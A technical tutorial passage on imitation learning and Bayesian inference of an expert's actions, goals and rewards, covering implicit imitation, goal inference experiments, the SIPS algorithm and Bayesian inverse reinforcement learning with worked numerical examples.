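The learner therefore needs to know how uncertain each estimate is. Besides the Dirichlet distributions for its own actions, it keeps one for the expert's unknown action. If one outcome has a count of α and the others have a total count of β, with prior counts included, the variance of its estimated probability is

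$$\sigma^2_{\text{model}} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

The variance of the action's value is then approximately

$$\sigma^2(s,a) = \gamma^2 \sum_{s'} \sigma^2_{\text{model}}(s,a,s')\,V(s')^2.$$

The confidence test has four steps:

1. The learner finds its best action according to its own model, and that action's value.
2. It calculates the value of the expert's unknown action from the expert's transitions.
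3. It subtracts c standard deviations from each value to get a lower bound.
4. It adopts the value with the higher lower bound, without the subtraction.

Dirichlet distributions with small counts are far from normal, so Price and Boutilier choose c using Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. With c = 5, at least 96% of the probability lies within the interval.

Suppose the expert never visited a certain square, from which a move might lead to a square worth 10 or one worth 0. With one prior count for each outcome and γ = 0.9, the expert's unknown action has a value of 4.5. The learner has tried each of its own actions there 18 times without reaching the better square, so its estimate is 0.45. The augmented equation alone would keep the value at 4.5. With c = 5, the lower bound is about −8.5 for the expert's action and −1.7 for the learner's. The learner's bound is higher,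 so it adopts 0.45.

This test is rough because the variance formula ignores the fact that when one outcome becomes more probable, the others must become less so. Price and Boutilier describe the result as a conservative overestimate. The formula also covers only uncertainty about the present move, although the values of later states are uncertain too.

When the expert's estimate passes the test, the learner should do what the expert does, but it doesn't know which of its own actions that is. It picks the one whose outcomes are most like the expert's, as measured by KL divergence:

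$$\kappa(s) = \arg\min_a \sum_{s'} \Pr\nolimits_L(s'\mid s,a)\,\log\frac{\Pr_L(s'\mid s,a)}{\Pr_E(s'\mid s)}.$$

The journal article describes this measure in words, but its printed formula omits Pr_L inside the logarithm, which can change the action the learner chooses. Suppose the expert reaches A from D four times in five. An action with the same odds has a divergence of 0, and an action that always reaches A has a divergence of 0.22. The printed formula gives 0.50 and 0.22, so a learner using it would choose the second action, which is the wrong one.

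Early in training, the learner's models are poor, so it may well pick the wrong action. It also takes a random action some of the time, so it eventually gathers enough data about every action. If actions have costs, the learner estimates the cost of the expert's action using the cost of the nearest action.

### What an expert adds when the abilities match

Price and Boutilier tested the method in grid worlds, averaging their results over ten runs. The expert followed a nearly optimal policy and took a random action about 1% of the time. A control agent used the same learning algorithm without an expert.

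On an open 10 × 10 grid, the learner with an expert improved faster than the control, and both reached the same optimal values. The advantage grew when the researchers enlarged the grid to 13 × 13. It shrank, but didn't disappear, when they raised the proportion of moves that went astray from 10% to 40%.

The largest gain came in a 25 × 25 maze with 286 obstacles. The solution took 133 steps, with dead ends of up to 22 steps branching off it. The learner with an expert built a reliable value function in about 20,000 steps, while the control took around 200,000. The control never reached the goal in its first 20,000 steps.

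Even after 200,000 steps, the control was still exploring so often that it reached the goal only four times per 1,000 steps, compared with an optimum of about six. Reducing exploration sooner would have slowed its learning further. The learner with an expert could stop exploring much earlier. The tenfold reduction applies only to the learner's own practice, and it requires an expert that can already solve the maze.

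The researchers also tried the confidence test on a grid designed to mislead the learner. They placed four islands worth 5 each in the middle of a 10 × 10 grid and enclosed them with obstacles, while the real goal was worth only 1. The learner's prior gave every move some chance of ending in any of the eight neighbouring squares, so the islands seemed reachable diagonally, although no action moved diagonally. The expert walked around the outside and provided no evidence about the squares next to the islands.

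Without the confidence test, the learner consistently got stuck near the islands. With c = 5, it consistently escaped, but did slightly worse than the control. The test therefore limited the harm from a misleading prior here, where the expert had nothing useful to offer.

Another experiment gave the expert and the learner different start and goal squares. The learner could take a long, safe route or a shortcut lined with squares that sent it back to the start. Both the learner and the control found the safe route first. The expert's route used the shortcut, and after watching the expert, the learner found the shortcut too and reached the goal almost twice as often. In a further test, neither of two experts travelled the learner's whole route, but the learner combined parts of both experts' routes with its own exploration and again learned much faster than the control.

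### When the learner can't make the expert's move

Suppose the expert on the six squares is a drone, and a wall between D and A stops the learner but not the drone. The expert still moves from D to A, so the augmented equation gives D a value of 7.29. The learner's best option from D is to cross the puddle, which has a value of 2.79.

The confidence test doesn't correct this error. Each time the drone crosses the wall, the learner correctly becomes more certain about what the drone does, but it wrongly assumes that one of its own actions has the same effect.

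While the inflated value lasts, the learner at D chooses the action that seems nearest to the expert's instead of the one best for itself. In a larger environment, the inflated value also draws the learner back from the surrounding states. The learner then stays in a small area and keeps trying a move it can't make, which Price and Boutilier call "lock-up".

Their remedy is a feasibility test. The learner presumes that it can match the expert's action in each state until the data show otherwise:

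1. It waits until it has a minimum number of observations.
2. For each of its own actions and each possible outcome, it compares the probability of that outcome with the expert's.
3. If any outcome's probabilities differ by more than chance would explain, it concludes that this action isn't the expert's.
4. If it rules out all of its own actions, it stops using the expert's transitions in that state and returns to the ordinary Bellman equation there.

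The comparison in the second step uses the statistic

$$z = \frac{\big|\Pr_L(s'\mid s,a)-\Pr_E(s'\mid s)\big|}{\sqrt{\dfrac{n_L\,\sigma_L^2+n_E\,\sigma_E^2}{n_L+n_E}}},$$

where n_L and n_E are the learner's and the expert's counts for that outcome, and σ_L² and σ_E² are the Dirichlet variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, a value lies more than Z standard deviations from its mean with a probability of at most 1/Z². The learner makes one comparison per outcome, so it divides the risk of a false alarm that it will accept by the number of outcomes. This is the Bonferroni correction. A total risk of 5% over two outcomes leaves 2.5% for each, and Z is then about 6.3.

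Suppose the drone has gone from D to A all three times, while the learner's "up" has failed all three times. With one prior count per outcome, the estimated chances of reaching A are 0.8 and 0.2, and z is about 3.7, so the learner can't yet rule out "up". If the pattern holds for ten observations of each, the estimates are 0.92 and 0.08, z is about 10.9, and the learner can rule out "up". Once it has also ruled out the other three actions, the value of D no longer depends on the drone.

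Waiting for more data is less risky than it may seem. If the learner overestimates a state's value because of the expert, the overestimate leads it to return to that state, and its failed attempts there provide the data for the test.

### Finding a way around the missing move

Rejecting the expert's move can cause the opposite problem. It lowers the value of D and of any states that lead to it. B is still worth 9, but if the learner has never crossed the puddle, its model of the moves from E is almost uniform, so little of that value reaches D. The learner may then stop exploring in this direction, although a two-move detour through E would take it back to the expert's route at B.

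If the learner's own model already contains a good detour, its value reaches D without help. Price and Boutilier call such a detour a bridge. If there is no bridge yet, k-step repair looks for one:

1. When the expert's action proves infeasible, the learner searches its own model for a path of at most k moves to a later point on the expert's route. The path must succeed with a high enough probability.
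2. If it finds one, it switches to the ordinary Bellman equation in that state.
3. If not, it keeps the expert's estimate for the time being, so that the state remains attractive, and explores from there with a random walk of k² steps. Such a walk ends about k steps away on average.
4. If it still has no bridge after n walks, it gives up on the repair and stops using the expert's estimate in that state.

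Here the learner keeps an estimate already known to be wrong so that it continues exploring nearby. The limit n stops this from going on forever. Price and Boutilier suggest that n should exceed about 8k − 4 on a grid where each square has eight neighbours and moves seldom go astray. They used k = 3 and n = 20, the value this formula gives. If n is very large, the learner can temporarily get stuck and do worse than an agent without an expert.

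### Results with different abilities

Price and Boutilier first gave the expert and the learner different sets of moves on an open 10 × 10 grid. The expert could move north, south, east or west, while the learner could move north, south, north-east or south-west. To match one move east, the learner had to go north-east and then south. With feasibility testing, the learner reached its best possible rate much sooner than the control. Without feasibility testing, it had some early successes but often got stuck, and the control overtook it.

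The pattern was similar when the expert and learner had the same moves but obstacles blocked the learner's path. In a harder version, obstacles covered all but two squares on the expert's route. The learner with feasibility testing still had a small advantage over the control. Its prior assigned some probability to moving from neighbouring squares onto the expert's route, so those squares also gained value and the learner could follow a path alongside the blocked one. The learner without the test got stuck at a doorway, beyond which the expert's route led into a wall.

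The river experiment tested repair. A river three squares wide separated the start from the goal. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and each step in the water gave a penalty of 0.2. The expert crossed by moving east, which the learner couldn't do in one move. With feasibility testing alone, the learner followed the expert into the river and lost reward, then judged the move infeasible and avoided the river. With repair and k = 3, it also lost reward at first, but it kept exploring until it found a bridge and then quickly learned the best route. The control found the goal only once in ten runs.

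Price and Boutilier chose these problems to show that feasibility testing and repair can be necessary. The results don't show how often real tasks need these techniques or how well they would work there. Repair by random walk could also damage a physical robot long before it completed 20 attempts.

### The conditions on which the method depends

All of these experiments used small grid worlds, the largest with 625 squares, so the learner could store its values and models in tables. The method as tested also relies on several assumptions:

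- The learner can work out its reward in any state, including states that it has never visited.
- It sees the expert's state at every step and knows which of its own states this corresponds to.
- The expert follows a fixed policy.
- The learner and the expert don't get in each other's way or affect each other's rewards.
- The learner can make most of the expert's moves, or replace them with short detours.

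Price and Boutilier suggest ways to relax several of these assumptions. For example, a learner could estimate the reward in the expert's states from features of states that it has visited itself. If the expert is partly hidden, the learner could keep a probability distribution over where the expert is. Another problem is that the expert may observe things that the learner can't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) treats this difference as a source of an "imitation gap".

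How useful an expert is depends on where its policy differs from the learner's best policy, as well as on how often. Price and Boutilier measure this with fracture, the average number of moves the learner needs to get from a state where the two policies disagree to the nearest state where they agree. With the wall between D and A, the policies disagree only at D, which is one move from E, so the fracture is 1.

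The researchers tested this measure in four environments, each with several loops on the way to the goal. The expert had learned to take the upper side of each loop, but the lower side was better for the learner. At one exploration setting, the learner found its best policy in 90% of runs when the fracture was 0.5, but in none when it was 1.7. With more exploration, it succeeded in all ten runs even at a fracture of 6. A learner can overcome a poorly matched expert, but it has to explore more, which reduces the saving.

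In theory, implicit imitation with enough exploration converges to the same optimal policy as learning without an expert. But practitioners usually reduce exploration quickly to benefit from the expert's guidance, and the learner may then settle for the expert's route when a better one exists.

### Inferring which action the expert took

The confidence test accepts or rejects the expert's record as a whole, and the nearest-action rule picks a single action even when the evidence barely favours it. *A Bayesian Approach to Imitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Price and Boutilier, 2003) replaces these all-or-nothing choices with a model that combines the learner's prior knowledge, its own experience and what it infers from the expert.

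One can derive a model of this kind from Bayes' rule. Suppose that in a given state the expert always takes the same action m, and that m is one of the learner's own actions. For each action a, let n_a be the learner's list of outcome counts, with prior counts included, and let e be the list of outcomes it has seen the expert reach. The probability that the expert's action was a is then

$$w_a = P(m=a\mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(m=a)\,\frac{B(n_a+e)}{B(n_a)}, \qquad B(n)=\frac{\prod_{s'}\Gamma(n(s'))}{\Gamma\big(\sum_{s'} n(s')\big)}.$$

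Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The ratio is the probability that action a would produce the expert's outcomes, averaged over the learner's beliefs about that action. The learner's own data about the other actions are equally probable whichever action the expert used, so they cancel.

If the expert did use a, its outcomes are further evidence about a, and the learner adds them to its own counts. If it didn't, they are irrelevant to a. The learner weights the two cases by their probabilities:

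$$\Pr(s'\mid s,a,\text{data}) = w_a\,\frac{n_a(s')+e(s')}{N_a+E} + (1-w_a)\,\frac{n_a(s')}{N_a},$$

where N_a and E are the totals of the two lists.

In one example, a state has two actions and two outcomes. The learner starts with one prior count for each outcome of each action and assigns equal probability to the expert using either action. It has tried action 1 four times, reaching outcome 1 three times and outcome 2 once. It has never tried action 2. It then sees the expert reach outcome 1 five times in a row.

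Under action 1, the first of these outcomes has probability 4/6. Each success adds one to both the success count and the total count, so the next has probability 5/7, and so on up to 8/10. The product is 2/9. Under action 2, the probabilities run from 1/2 to 5/6 and their product is 1/6. The ratio of the first product to the second is therefore 4 to 3.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of outcome 1, from the learner's own data | 0.67 | 0.50 |
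| Probability of the expert's five outcomes | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Probability that the expert used this action | 4/7 | 3/7 |
| Chance of outcome 1 if the expert used it | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Chance of outcome 1, all evidence combined | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The combined estimate for action 2 is 3/7 × 6/7 + 4/7 × 1/2, or about 0.65. The learner has never tried this action, but the estimate has risen from 0.50 because the expert may have been using it. The nearest-action rule would pick action 1.

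If the learner now tries action 2 once and gets outcome 2, the probability that the expert used action 2 falls from 43% to 18%. The estimate for action 2 drops to about 0.41. Although the learner hasn't tried action 1 again, the estimate for action 1 rises to about 0.79 because the expert's successes now count mostly as evidence for that action.

The learner can also use the posterior to decide what is worth trying. Before that extra attempt, its better action had a 0.75 chance of reaching outcome 1. If it knew which action the expert used, it could choose that action and raise the expected chance to about 0.83. Finding out the expert's action could therefore add at most 0.08 to the chance of success on the next move. An augmented backup would instead use the expert's estimated chance, 0.86, as if the learner already knew how to achieve it. That also encourages exploration, but it doesn't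 separate what the learner can do now from what it might gain by finding out more.

*Accelerating reinforcement learning through imitation* (Price, 2002) derives a Bayesian version of implicit imitation and illustrates in several experiments how it combines the expert's record with prior knowledge and optimal exploration. Price and Boutilier also report that, when the learner can see all of the relevant states, their Bayesian model makes exploration more effective. Planning with such a model is harder than using the augmented equation, because the full distribution over an action's long-term value has no simple formula.

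The derivation above still assumes that the expert's action is one of the learner's own. One can relax this by adding the hypothesis that the expert used some other action, about which the learner knows nothing. Suppose that in the drone example the learner has tried each of its four actions ten times at D and never reached A, while the drone has succeeded ten times. With one prior count each for success and failure, the drone's record has a probability of about 1 in 350,000 under any of the learner's actions and 1 in 11 under the new hypothesis. If all five hypotheses have equal prior probability, the learner is more than 99.9% sure that it can't copy the move, and the drone's successes barely affect its estimates for its own actions.

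With fewer observations, the extra hypothesis reduces the expert's influence less. If the three hypotheses in the two-action example had equal prior probabilities, the posterior weights would be 0.4 for action 1, 0.3 for action 2 and 0.3 for an action that the learner lacks. The estimate for action 2 would then rise to 0.61 instead of 0.65.

Equal prior probabilities don't account for the expert's reasons for acting. If the learner knew that the expert wanted to reach the dock, it could give more weight to actions that lead there. When the learner knows what the actions do, it can infer the goal from the expert's choices.

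## Inferring which goal the expert was pursuing

Goal inference needs a record of the expert's actions, a model of what those actions do, and a short list of possible goals. It produces a probability for each goal. The learner can then plan its own way to the most probable goal instead of repeating the expert's moves.

A goal in this sense is a simple reward function that gives reward only in one target state. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning extends the same reasoning to reward functions in general.

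### How an expert with a goal chooses actions

The learner has to know how probable each action would be under each goal. It could assume that the expert always takes the best action, but a single wasted step would then rule out the true goal completely. The Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a\mid s,g)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q_g(s,a')}}.$$

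Here Q_g(s,a) is the Q-value of action a if the goal is g and the expert acts optimally afterwards. β sets how reliably the expert picks the better action. At β = 0 the expert chooses at random, and at large β it almost always takes the best action. If two actions differ by 0.2 in Q-value and β is 10, the better one is e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

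Bayes' rule then gives the posterior over goals:

$$P(g\mid s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)\;\propto\;P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(a_t\mid s_t,g).$$

The transition probabilities don't appear in this formula. *A Probabilistic Framework for Model-Based Imitation Learning* (Shon, Grimes and colleagues, 2004) points out that the outcome of an action doesn't depend on the expert's goal, so these probabilities are the same for every goal and cancel. The learner still needs them to calculate the Q-values. If it has only a video, it also needs them when it adds up the probabilities of all the actions that could have caused each change of state.

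### Two goals on a grid

Suppose the expert starts at (0,0). Goal A is three squares up at (0,3), and goal B is three squares to the right at (3,0). The move that reaches the goal earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, β is 10, and both goals have a prior probability of one half. The expert can move in all four directions, but we compare only up and right to keep the arithmetic short.

If the goal is A, going up first gets the expert there in three moves, and the Q-value is 0.9², or 0.81. Going right first adds a step out and a step back. The expert then arrives on the fifth move, and the Q-value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The probability of going up is therefore

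$$P(\text{up}\mid A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10\,(0.81-0.656)}}\approx 0.82.$$

By symmetry, an expert that wants B goes up with probability 0.18. One move up therefore raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.82. The second move works the same way, with new Q-values:

| Observed move | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up from (0,0) | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
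| Up from (0,1) | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.95 |

With β = 1, the first move would have raised the probability of A to only 0.54. With β = 50, the probability would have risen above 0.999, which is reasonable only if this expert almost never makes a mistake.

Suppose someone blocks the two squares between the start and A. A clone still moves up, into the obstacle. A learner that has inferred that the goal is A gets there in five moves by going right, up three times, then left. Its first move never appeared in the demonstration. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) uses an inferred goal in this way to predict what an agent will do when the constraints of its environment change.

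The demonstration has to come from a situation in which the best action depends on the goal. If the obstacle had been there from the start, going right would have been the best first move for both goals, and seeing the expert go right would have left the probability of A at about 0.49.

### Imitating the goal instead of the route

Verma and Rao, in *Goal-Based Imitation as Probabilistic Inference over Graphical Models*, built a learner that both infers goals and plans actions. They tested it in a 7 × 7 maze with three possible goals, where moves don't always have the intended result. Before observing any demonstrations, the learner repeatedly picks a start and a goal at random, plans a route with its current model of the maze, tries the route, and updates the model from the result. Whenever it reaches the goal, it also updates its policy for that goal.

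The learner then uses its own policies in place of the expert's. For example, it estimates the probability that the expert would go left on the way to goal 1 as the probability that the learner would. The learner therefore doesn't have to model the expert separately, but the method works only if the expert approaches the task in roughly the same way.

Verma and Rao gave the learner a noisy demonstration that made a detour and stopped before reaching any goal. The learner picked the most probable goal and went there without the detour. A learner that only copied the demonstration would have repeated the detour and had nothing to copy after the last recorded step.

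In a second test, the learner had to move at the same time as the expert, who was sometimes hidden from view. It weighted its policy for each goal by that goal's current probability:

$$P(a_t\mid o_{1:t})=\sum_g P(a_t\mid g,o_{1:t})\,P(g\mid o_{1:t}),$$

where o₁ to o_t are its observations of the expert so far. While the expert was out of sight, the learner kept moving towards the areas where the goal was likely to be, and it caught up when the expert reappeared.

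These examples come from one small maze and don't include success rates over many runs. Verma and Rao expect that a humanoid robot would need an extremely large number of practice trials, although its physical limits would rule out many states.

Shon and colleagues had earlier estimated the action probabilities from the expert's past behaviour. Their learner practised for 500 steps in a maze with three known goals and watched four demonstrations. They then tested its goal inference on one of these demonstrations, a 47-step route, and the true goal was the most probable in every block of about eight steps. The test was easy because the learner had already trained on that route. This approach can learn an expert's habits, including bad ones, but it has little data for places the earlier demonstrations didn't cover, whereas a planner can calculate Q-values there too.

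### How well the model matches human judgement

In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum tested whether the Boltzmann-rational model describes how people infer goals from behaviour. They showed volunteers animations of a dot moving through a simple maze and told them the dot was an alien heading for one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, and in some mazes it had a gap. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

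The researchers compared several assumptions about goals. In the simplest, the alien has one fixed goal. Another lets the goal change along the way, and a third allows one subgoal to visit first. They also tried a shortcut that uses only the alien's latest move. The table gives the correlations between each version and people's average ratings, cross-validated to guard against overfitting:

| Assumption | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: goal at an earlier moment | Experiment 3: next route |
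|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The shortcut does nearly as well as the best model in the first experiment because most paths there clearly indicate one goal. Their predictions differ on a few trials in the mazes with a gap in the wall. In these trials, the alien goes around the wall and then makes some moves that fit A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The full model reproduces this result because it uses the whole path, while the shortcut gives the two goals about equal probability.

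In the third experiment, which tested subgoals, volunteers watched up to four complete routes and then judged which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting point. Enough subgoals can explain any path perfectly, so the model gives more complicated goals a lower prior probability. One small deviation then looks like noise, but repeated detours through the same square from different starting points are strong evidence that the alien means to go there.

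An overly simple list of goals also distorts the estimate of β. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted people's ratings best with β = 0.5, because it could explain a change of direction only as noise. The changing-goal model fitted best with β = 2.

In the grid example, A has a probability of 0.95 after two moves up. If the expert then turns right at (0,2), a learner that assumes a fixed goal lowers that probability to 0.77. A learner that allows a 10% chance that the expert switched goals just before turning lowers it to 0.51.

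The experiments had 16, 16 and 23 participants, and all of the mazes were simple. The high correlations show that the model describes people's judgements in this setting, but they don't show that those judgements are correct. The version of the model with changing goals was best in the first two experiments but did poorly in the third. Someone building a learner therefore has to decide which goals to list and whether goals can change or have parts.

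### Whether infants reason this way

*Rational imitation in preverbal infants* (Gergely, Bekkering and Király, 2002) reported a much-cited result that seems to show goal inference at 14 months. Infants watched an adult switch on a light-box by bending forward and touching it with her forehead. Some saw her do this with her hands free, and others saw her do it while holding a blanket around herself with both hands. When the infants got the box a week later, 69% (nine of 13) of those who had seen free hands used their heads, compared with 21% (three of 14) of those who had seen the blanket. All the infants also used their hands.

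Bayes' rule can explain such a difference. Suppose an infant starts with a probability of 0.2 that using the head has some advantage. An adult with free hands might use her head 90% of the time if it has an advantage and 5% of the time if it doesn't. Seeing her do so raises the probability to about 0.82. An adult whose hands are full has to use her head whether or not it has an advantage, so seeing her do it leaves the probability at 0.2.

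Other researchers have offered explanations that don't involve reasoning about the adult's choice. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012) proposed in *Rethinking 'rational imitation' in 14-month-old infants* that the blanket distracted the infants. The Max Planck Society's press release *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking* describes a replication that supports this. The infants first spent five minutes getting used to an adult wrapped in the blanket. Her hands were still occupied during the demonstration, but about 70% of the infants copied the head touch, according to the copy of the release at TherapyToronto. If the infants had been reasoning about her hands, the rate should have stayed low.

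Another explanation is motor resonance, in which watching an action activates an infant's plan for a matching movement it can already make. Sperotto (2012), in *Rationality or Resonance*, attributes this account to a 2011 paper by Paulus and colleagues, including Bekkering, who had also worked on the original study.

The original samples were small, and the blanket result is hard to reconcile with the rational explanation. Moritz Daum, who led the Max Planck research group, concluded that rational thinking can be ruled out as the reason for selective imitation at this age. His conclusion goes a little beyond the replication, since infants might infer goals in other situations, but the light-box task is no longer good evidence that they do.

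### Experts who plan imperfectly

The Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes when it acts, but knows the exact value of every action. People often make a different kind of mistake, in which they plan only a few steps ahead, commit to the plan and later discover that it doesn't work.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a maze of locked doors, keys and gems. Each key works only once. In one run, an expert who wants the blue gem spends its only key on a door near the gem, without noticing a second locked door behind it, and can no longer reach the gem. Under a model based on optimal Q-values, this mistake lowers the probability that the expert wants the blue gem, because an expert who wanted it and saw the whole problem would have gone for the other keys first.

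In their model, the expert searches for a plan but gives up after exploring a random number of states, about 38 on average with their standard settings. It carries out the unfinished plan and searches again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The learner infers the goal with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS):

1. The learner draws a set of hypotheses, each with a goal and an empty plan.
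2. Whenever a hypothesis has no planned action for the present state, the learner runs the limited search to extend its plan.
3. It compares the state that each hypothesis predicts with the state it observes, and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted well.
4. If a few hypotheses come to hold most of the weight, it replaces the weak ones with copies of the strong ones. It can also try out a different goal, or a new plan from around the point where the prediction went wrong.

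A goal's probability is the total weight of the hypotheses that share it. Unlike with the Boltzmann model, the learner doesn't have to solve the whole task for every goal in advance.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian IRL that assumed a Boltzmann-rational expert. They also ran a version of this baseline that had access to the experts' paths in advance, which helped it to calculate the relevant Q-values but would be impossible in live use. The accuracy figures give the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first after three quarters of the demonstration:

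| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann baseline | Baseline with advance access | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% | 2.55 | 0.16 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% | 0.86 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% | 4.15 | 63.6 |
| Detecting computer intrusions | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28.0 | 1,069 |

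The baseline did no better than guessing on two of the tasks, largely because its Q-values hadn't converged. With advance access, it beat SIPS on all four tasks at this stage. On the taxi task, which has only 125 states, the ordinary baseline was both faster and more accurate than SIPS. The main advantage of SIPS in these results is therefore its practicality in large tasks.

The evidence for the more realistic model of the expert comes from failed and roundabout plans. In a small pilot study, eight people judged the expert's goal at intervals in ten demonstrations, six of which contained such plans. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with SIPS and 0.51 with the baseline that had advance access. In one demonstration, the expert turned back to fetch a key that it needed only for the blue gem. People and SIPS switched to the blue gem, but the baseline still gave the yellow gem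 a high probability, because under the Boltzmann model undoing an earlier move can easily be a mistake.

The accuracy tests favoured SIPS because its own model of limited planning generated the imperfect demonstrations. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore also tested it on demonstrations by five people. The true goal ranked first in 79% of cases on the doors task and 73% on the word task, so the method doesn't need the expert to plan exactly as its model assumes, though the true goal must still be on the list.

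### When the expert is teaching

So far, the expert has simply been doing the task, but someone who knows that a learner is watching may act differently. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who chooses a demonstration by considering what an observer would infer from it:

$$P_{\text{show}}(j\mid g)=\frac{P_{\text{obs}}(g\mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'}P_{\text{obs}}(g\mid j')^{\alpha}}.$$

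Here j is a whole demonstration, and P_obs(g|j) is the posterior of an observer who assumes an ordinary Boltzmann-rational expert. α sets how strongly the teacher prefers informative demonstrations. For the ordinary expert, Ho and colleagues use λ for what this section calls 1/β, so a higher λ means more noise.

One of their examples is a grid three squares wide and two high. Suppose the expert starts in the middle of the bottom row, with goal X in the top left corner and goal Y in the top right. The expert can reach X in two moves, either left then up or up then left. Both routes are equally good, so suppose an ordinary expert who wants X takes each 45% of the time. An expert who wants Y might end up at X by mistake, going up first 8% of the time and left first 2% of the time. An observer who sees "left, up" then gives X a probability of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for "up, left". With α =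 10, the teacher takes the clearer route about 77% of the time.

In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while others, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often people took the route that best distinguished that goal from the other two. Out of three trials per goal, the teachers took that route 1.82 times on average, and the non-teachers took it 1.05 times.

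In the second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points. Some people were only doing the task, and they took efficient routes. Others were teaching a partner which colours were safe, which the partner would need to know on a different grid. The teachers went out of their way to step on several safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A noisier model of the ordinary expert didn't explain this behaviour as well as the teaching model did, so the extra steps weren't just mistakes.

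Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the expert is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' demonstrations. Asking people to show a task instead of just performing it may therefore be an easy way to improve the data without changing the learning algorithm.

A learner that knows it is being taught can also learn from what the teacher leaves out, by using P_show as the probability of the demonstration in Bayes' rule. Suppose an orange tile is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and the expert doesn't step on it. Assume that any expert avoids a dangerous tile 95% of the time. An expert who is only doing the task might still miss a safe tile half of the time, so the probability that the tile is safe falls from 0.5 to about 0.34. A teacher would step on a safe tile perhaps 90%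 of the time to show that it is safe, so the probability falls to about 0.10 instead. Ho and colleagues didn't test this kind of learner. It would be too quick to conclude that a tile is dangerous if the expert wasn't trying to teach.

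## Inferring a reward function with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Goal inference works only if someone can list the possible goals. A driver weighs speed, comfort and the gaps between cars in unknown proportions, so no short list covers the possibilities. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead applies Bayes' rule to all possible reward functions. On the six squares, a reward function is a list of six numbers, one for each square, and the posterior is a probability density over all such lists.

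### The prior, the likelihood and the posterior

The prior describes which rewards are plausible before the learner sees any demonstrations. If the learner knows nothing about the rewards, every value within some range can be equally likely in each state. If most states probably have rewards near zero, a normal or Laplace distribution centred on zero is a better choice. For a task with a few goals, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a beta distribution that makes values near either end of the range most likely.

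These priors treat each state separately, but a prior can also link states. In an adventure game, states that differ only in whether a door is locked often have similar rewards. Ramachandran and Amir recovered the rewards in such games more accurately with a prior that linked neighbouring states than with a uniform or normal prior.

The likelihood usually comes from the Boltzmann-rational model. For a reward function r, the posterior is then

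$$p(r\mid \mathcal D)\;\propto\; p(r)\prod_{(s,a)\in \mathcal D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a')}},$$

where D is the set of recorded state-action pairs and Q*_r gives the optimal Q-values under r.

As in goal inference, the transition probabilities cancel if the learner knows them, because they are the same for every reward function. If the learner doesn't know how often the wheels slip at D, the chance of a slip is another unknown to infer and has to stay in the formula. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) describes a version for this case that infers the dynamics and the reward together.

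Ramachandran and Amir's own formula keeps the numerators of the one above but treats the denominators as a constant, although they depend on the reward. Suppose a task never ends and γ is 0.9. Adding 1 to every reward raises every Q-value by 10 and doesn't change which action is best. With β = 1, however, their formula multiplies the likelihood of each observed action by about 22,000, which favours the new reward. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* calls the 2007 likelihood an ad hoc choice and probably the weakest point of the method. The paper uses the normalised formula and also puts a prior on β, so the learner can infer how reliable the expert is.

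### Sampling rewards with PolicyWalk

This posterior has no simple formula because its denominator adds up the probability of the demonstrations over every possible reward function. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the denominator. It takes a random walk through the reward functions that, in the long run, spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, in which the denominator cancels.

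Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward functions whose points are a distance δ apart:

1. It picks a starting reward function at random and computes the best policy for it.
2. It proposes a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. It computes the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed reward.
4. If some action now beats the policy's choice in any state, it updates the policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions.
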